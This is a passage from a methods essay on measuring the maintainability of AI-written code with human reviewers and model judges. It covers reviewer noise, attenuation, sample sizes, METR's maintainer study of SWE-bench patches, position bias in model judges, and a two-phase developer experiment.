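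| Repeated items | Show whether a reviewer's standard has moved | Reviewers may remember their first score |
| Recorded review time | Shows when reviewers speed up | Practice and carelessness look alike |
| Position in the analysis, including its interaction with condition | Shows whether the lead changes during a session | Needs many ratings |

Repeated items are most useful if the team varies the gap between the two copies. Scores that change in both directions after a short gap reflect ordinary inconsistency. If scores mostly rise or mostly fall after a long gap, the reviewer's standard has probably drifted. A pause button like the one in Baum and colleagues' experiment helps to separate review time from interruptions, though some reviewers will forget to press it.

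Asking reviewers whether order affected them is less useful, because they cannot know how they would have done with a different order. *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark of people coding with AI, includes a questionnaire on whether earlier tasks influenced later ones. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, 72.6% of participants denied that position had affected whether they found the first bug. The researchers take this as a mismatch between perception and reality, but most of the denials could be correct. Detection differed by only 25 percentage points between the two positions, so perhaps a quarter of participants would have had a different result in the other group.

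### Why finding no order effect proves little

Suppose four reviewers each rate all 120 programs in random order, and production's lead grows from 0.2 points in the first half of each session to 0.5 in the second. Each combination of prompt and half has 120 ratings. If scatter has a standard deviation of 1 point and is the only source of chance variation, the estimate of the 0.3-point growth has a standard deviation of √(4/120), or 0.18. The team would have about a 37% chance of detecting the growth, and would need about 12 reviewers to raise that to 80%.

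Baum and colleagues tested whether reviewers find more bugs per hour when related parts of a code change appear together. In one comparison, with 18 people, the median was 8.7 bugs an hour in the better arrangement and 5.5 in the worse one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). An approximate 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.7 to 5.7 bugs an hour, so the data were compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

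Average scores can hide fatigue or drift, even in a large sample. If half the reviewers become stricter and half more lenient, the average can stay level even though every reviewer's standard changes. Estimating a separate trend for each reviewer can reveal this. Fatigue may also make scores more scattered without changing the average, so the team should compare the spread of scores early and late in each session.

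## How reviewer disagreement limits an experiment's conclusions

Random disagreement between reviewers favours neither condition, but it makes a real difference harder to detect. A team can compensate by having reviewers rate more programs. When reviewers disagree about which condition is better, rating more programs is not enough, and the team needs more reviewers to learn which condition reviewers in general would prefer.

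### How noise raises the number of items

Researchers often express the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, so that they can compare results from different scales. Scores vary more than true quality does, because they also contain scatter. If a single score has reliability *r*, the standard deviation of the scores is 1/√*r* times the standard deviation of true quality. The average gap between the conditions stays the same, so

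observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √*r*.

Reviewer disagreement makes the standardized difference between two groups look smaller than it is, an effect called attenuation. If one reviewer's reliability were 0.4, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as 0.5 × √0.4 = 0.32. The gap in points does not shrink, but disagreement increases the spread of scores it is measured against.

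An experiment needs about 15.7/*d*² items in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference *d* with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The formula assumes that items are independent and that scores are equally spread out in both conditions. The table applies this formula to a true difference of 0.5, using the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate the reliability of the average of three reviewers' scores.

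| Ratings of each item | Reliability | Observed difference | Items per condition | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, free of noise | 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 | 126 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.32 | 157 | 314 |
| Average of three | 0.67 | 0.41 | 94 | 564 |

Averaging ratings from three reviewers reduces the number of items an experiment needs but increases the total number of ratings. A model can easily write new programs, so a team with limited reviewer time does better to collect one rating for each of many programs. Several ratings per item make more sense when items are scarce, as with real bugs from a few projects.

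A team that planned for 63 items per condition without accounting for noise would have only a 43% chance of detecting the difference. It would also tend to exaggerate any difference it detected, because an observed difference must be at least 0.35 to be statistically significant, and the expected observed difference is 0.32.

Researchers can correct for the attenuation by dividing the observed difference by √*r*, where *r* is the reliability of the ratings. This adds no evidence, because it widens the margin of error by the same factor. The correction also depends on an estimate of *r* that is often rough. An observed difference of 0.32 becomes 0.64 if the reliability is 0.25, but 0.43 if it is 0.55.

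Comparing two programs for the same task reduces the required sample size less when ratings are noisy, because the rating errors in the two scores don't cancel. If the true quality of the two programs correlates at 0.5, pairing with perfect ratings would halve the requirement, from 63 programs per condition to 31 tasks. With a reliability of 0.4, pairing would reduce it only from 157 programs per condition to 126 tasks.

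### What more items cannot fix

A reviewer who dislikes programs split across many files will mark the production programs down on task after task. A fuller model of a score has a term for such preferences:

score = overall average + condition + task + reviewer's severity + reviewer's preference for the condition + task's response to the condition + scatter.

Severity and task difficulty drop out when the team subtracts one condition's score from the other's. If *k* reviewers each rate both programs for *n* tasks, what remains is

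variance of the average difference = *P*/*k* + *Q*/*n* + 2*S*/(*kn*).

*P* is the variance between reviewers in how much better they find one condition, *Q* is the variance between tasks in the effect of the condition, and *S* is the variance of the scatter. Adding tasks reduces the second and third terms but not *P*/*k*.

In the invented example, scatter has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the production prompt's true lead is 0.2 points. Suppose the lead also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between reviewers and 0.5 points between tasks.

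| Reviewers | Tasks | Tasks per reviewer | Ratings in total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 480 | ±0.37 |
| 4 | 600 | 600 | 4,800 | ±0.30 |
| 16 | 60 | 60 | 1,920 | ±0.21 |
| 40 | 60 | 6 | 480 | ±0.24 |

With only four reviewers, using ten times as many tasks barely narrows the margin of error. Spreading the original 480 ratings over 40 reviewers narrows it by about a third, though the team has to recruit and train 36 more people.

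Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit for model judges that score answers to chat questions. Anand treats reliability as how consistently an experiment separates the systems it compares. With a single judge, reliability can never exceed

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from the judge's preferences for particular systems),

however many questions the systems answer. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. It was 0.80 for the six current models in the panel. Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77.

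Human reviewers may have stronger preferences of this kind. In an older collection of rated article summaries, Anand found that experts' preferences produced 0.34 times as much variance as differences between systems did, while model judges' preferences produced 0.07 to 0.13 times as much. By the formula above, the ceiling is about 0.75 for one expert and 0.90 for three. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for experts who rate code.

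A mixed-effects model can estimate these sources of variation together. In the notation of the statistical language R, the model for the invented example is

```r
score ~ prompt + (1 + prompt | reviewer) + (1 + prompt | task)
```

The first `prompt` is the average effect the team wants to estimate. Each `1` allows for a reviewer's severity or a task's difficulty, and each `prompt` in brackets lets the effect differ between reviewers or tasks.

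If every reviewer rates every program, a simpler calculation that uses only each reviewer's average gives much the same answer for reviewers. Suppose that production leads by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 points in three reviewers' scores and trails by 0.2 in the fourth's. The average lead across the four reviewers is 0.2. An analysis that treats all 240 pairs of scores as independent gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.38, so the team would announce an effect. An analysis of the four reviewers' averages gives −0.34 to 0.74, which includes zero.

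The narrow interval covers only what these four reviewers think of these programs, which may be enough if they are the only maintainers the code will ever have, while the wide interval covers maintainers in general. Four reviewers are also too few for a mixed-effects model to estimate how much reviewers differ. The software may estimate that variation as zero, which produces the narrow interval again.

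### METR's review of patches that pass tests

METR's maintainer study, published in March 2026, tested whether projects would merge patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of Python projects took part, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 golden patches, the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The patches were for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

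The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. METR told them that some patches were written by people but not which ones. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed tests and asked them not to object to missing tests. METR counted AI patches that had failed the tests as rejected. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 of these patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where valid work had failed the tests.

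The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches, although the projects had merged every one. On average they judged a golden patch about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over small remaining fixes. To account for these rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The golden patches all passed the tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

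After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% were accepted by maintainers.

METR also found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly from older to newer models (standard error 5.5), which it considers weak evidence. The difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at release. The gap narrowed over time in scikit-learn.

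The 68% comes from 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%. Dividing a raw rate of 34% by values in that range gives adjusted rates from 42% to 62%. Over the same range, the 24-point gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points and the difference in trend from about 5 to 13 points a year. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. Combining it with METR's standard error widens the 95% interval for the gap from 19–30 points to roughly 16–33.

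Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept a share *f* of bad patches, the share of patches that are really good is

(raw rate − *f*) / (0.68 − *f*).

For a raw rate of 34%, this gives 50% if *f*, the share of bad patches that maintainers accept, is zero, but 41% if it is one in ten. In the second case, the division would overstate the models' performance, and the true gap would be wider than 24 points.

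The small number of reviewers is a bigger limitation. The gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or its maintainer was unusually strict. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so the study has no direct measure of their agreement.

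METR calculated its intervals by resampling patches, which treats the maintainers as fixed. In Anand's data on model judges, intervals that resampled only items were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow. Treating METR's three projects as a sample of all projects gives an average gap of 28 points, with an interval from −4 to 61 that is wide mostly because there are only three projects.

The maintainers may also have guessed which patches came from AI. METR points out that they might have recognised golden patches from their own projects, which could have raised the 68%, or noticed habits typical of models, which could have lowered acceptance of AI patches. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests. But to explain the whole gap between that and 68%, suspicion would have to make them reject more than four in ten AI patches that they would otherwise have accepted, which is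 far more than any effect of an AI label in the experiments described earlier.

Review order is a smaller concern. Maintainers saw different patches for the same issue in separate waves, and the test mentioned earlier found no clear order effect. Its 95% interval runs from a fall in acceptance of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9, so a moderate drift is still possible.

The evidence still supports the existence of the gap, at least for these projects and models. The gap appeared in all three projects, and it was about as large when METR counted any patch that maintainers rated at least 80% ready. Its size is much less certain, and so is METR's headline claim that roughly half of test-passing patches would not be merged. If the baseline is anywhere from 55% to 81%, that share would be between 29% and 52%.

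The evidence does not support the slower trend, and comparisons between models are tentative. METR considers GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models at code quality, but bases this on about 60 patches per recent model and the tastes of four people. The acceptance rates are also out of date, because the leading system now passes nearly all of these tests and maintainers might view its patches quite differently.

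### When reviewers have different standards

The attenuation formula treats disagreement between reviewers as error around one true score. One objection is that maintainers decide what their project accepts and are entitled to different standards, so a maintainer who rejects a patch that a colleague would merge has not made a mistake.

If the objection is right, the "true difference" is only an average over some group of reviewers, and the team has to say which group. Correcting for attenuation also makes no sense, because it would estimate the verdict of an imaginary reviewer with no preferences. In METR's study, the raw acceptance rate is the better estimate of how often these maintainers would merge a patch as submitted. The adjusted rate is more useful for comparing the patches with work that the projects once accepted.

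When reviewers disagree, their average may not match any reviewer's judgment. Suppose that eight of twelve reviewers rate the production programs 0.6 points better and the other four rate them 0.6 points worse. The average lead is 0.2 points, a third of the size of the difference each reviewer sees. The team should report each reviewer's lead, background and reasons. It could also report that two thirds of the reviewers preferred the production prompt, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 90% for the share of reviewers in general who would prefer it.

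The team can test whether such preferences are stable, without collecting more ratings, by splitting the tasks into two random halves and calculating each reviewer's lead for production in each half. If the same reviewers favour production in both halves, the reviewers have different standards. If the leads in the two halves are unrelated, the apparent differences between reviewers are mostly scatter. With 30 tasks in each half and scatter of 1 point, each lead has a standard error of about 0.26, so the test works only if the preferences are fairly strong or there are many reviewers.

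Some stable differences between reviewers are still errors, because a reviewer who misread the rubric will misread it consistently. Asking reviewers for their reasons helps distinguish these mistakes ("I thought 1 was the best score") from differences in standards ("I maintain numerical code and prefer one file").

### Checking model judges against people

As described earlier, noise in human ratings limits how closely even a perfect model judge can match them. In general, if the judge's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's,

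correlation with the reviewer = correlation with true quality × √*r*,

where *r* is the reliability of the human scores. A perfect judge would therefore correlate at only 0.63 with a reviewer whose reliability is 0.4. A judge that correlates with true quality at 0.8 would reach 0.51 and look mediocre. Against the average of three such reviewers, the perfect judge would reach 0.82.

The same limit applies to accept-or-reject decisions. In the earlier example, two reviewers who were each wrong about 8% of the time agreed on about 85% of patches. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on only about 92%. A benchmark that counts the other 8% or so as the judge's errors cannot measure improvement beyond about 92% agreement.

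A judge whose correlation with the reviewers exceeds the limit is suspect, because this can happen only if the judge shares their errors. For instance, both may overrate long comments, or the judge's developers may have tuned it on the same reviewers' scores. Shared errors can also inflate a correlation that stays below the limit, so even a modest correlation does not show that the judge can identify maintainable code.

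In Anand's data on summaries, adding model judges and articles raised the judges' reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but their rank correlation with the consensus of three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and then stayed flat. Noise in the experts' consensus probably explains part of the shortfall. Given the 0.90 ceiling for three experts, the correlation with a noise-free expert consensus would have been roughly 0.8. The remaining gap suggests that the judges also valued different things from the experts.

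A fairer test compares the judge with a human who faces the same limit. The team can leave out one reviewer at a time and measure how well that reviewer and the judge each match the average of the rest. A judge that does as well as the omitted reviewer could replace one member of the panel. The test cannot show that the judge is better than the panel, because the panel's average is the standard.

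### Choosing between two programs

Reviewers can compare two programs and say which they would rather maintain, instead of scoring each one. How severe a reviewer is then has no effect, and reviewers need not agree on what a score of 4 means.

Anand tested model judges both on scoring answers one at a time and on choosing between two answers. When choosing, four judges compared answers from 12 systems with those from a fixed baseline model on 24 questions. The judges' preferences for particular systems almost disappeared, and the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1). Anand concludes that the ceiling is a problem when judges score answers one at a time, and that a single judge is enough when the task is to choose between answers.

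The advantage of choices over scores is probably smaller than this suggests. Anand compares the result with ceilings of 0.60 to 0.80 for scores, but those ceilings mostly come from the panel with the weak and outdated judges. With the six current judges, scores had ceilings of 0.80 to 0.93 across four sets of questions. When Anand dropped the oldest systems, the interval for choices extended down to 0.82. Choices still look better, but part of the gain may come from better judges and the wide range of systems.

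Asking judges to choose between two answers introduced a new bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of win rates. For one system the advantage was 25 points. People may be less sensitive to position, but a team should still show each program first to half of the reviewers. Anand also estimates that 70% of the published improvements were too small to distinguish from noise with one judge, even with 500 to 805 questions and each pair of answers shown in both orders.

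A choice between two programs also gives less information than a score for each. In the invented example, with a true lead of 0.2 points and scatter of 1 point, a reviewer would choose the production program about 56% of the time. Leaving aside variation between tasks and reviewers, the team would need about 620 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the lead, compared with about 390 pairs of scores. Choices would be more efficient only if seeing the programs side by side reduced scatter by more than a fifth, which seems plausible, but the team would need a pilot to check.

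Reviewers could also rate how much better the chosen program is on a short scale, which would recover some of the lost information. But side-by-side comparison is still subject to the leaks and contrast effects described earlier, and it does not remove differences in taste between reviewers.

### Having other developers extend the code

A team can avoid ratings by measuring how easily other developers change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did this in a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, in late 2024, developers added a feature to a Java web application for recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new developers, working without AI, each extended one of these solutions. They were randomly assigned code from the AI group (40 people) or the other group (35).

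The second developers extended the work of "an unknown Task 1 developer". They didn't know who that developer was, but they had reason to wonder whether the person had used AI, because they had volunteered for an experiment advertised as being about "Software Development with AI Assistants". Suspicion matters less here than in a rating experiment, because the main outcomes were completion time and measures of the finished code. It could still affect how much care the second developers took and how productive they felt.

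| Outcome of the second task | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| CodeHealth, an automated quality score from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Borg and colleagues report no systematic advantage or disadvantage for maintainability, which is accurate but easy to overstate, because the 95% interval for completion time ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI group's code. A separate Bayesian analysis suggested a small CodeHealth gain of about 0.10 points when the first developer was a habitual AI user. The first author works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth.

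The second phase of the experiment was smaller than planned, with 75 people instead of the 128 that Borg and colleagues had calculated they needed to detect a standardised difference of 0.5. Their calculation is essentially the same as the one that gave 63 items per condition above. With 75 people, they had a 57% chance of detecting a difference that large and a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2.

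Completion time is also a noisy measure. Some developers finished within half an hour and one took 13 hours. About half the participants did not work in one sitting, so the researchers largely replaced the recorded times with participants' own estimates. Each person extended only one solution, so differences in speed between developers did not cancel out.

Dropout could have hidden an effect as well. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If bad code made some of the others give up, the completion times leave out the worst cases.

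Borg and colleagues' experiment studied developers who used AI assistants, so it cannot show how easily people maintain code that an agent wrote alone. A similar experiment on the two prompts could have each developer extend a throwaway program for one task and a production program for another, with tasks and prompts paired at random. Comparing each developer's two results would control for differences in general speed between developers. The experiment would take much longer than a review, because one change in Borg and colleagues' experiment typically took more than two hours, and a reviewer could rate several programs in that time.
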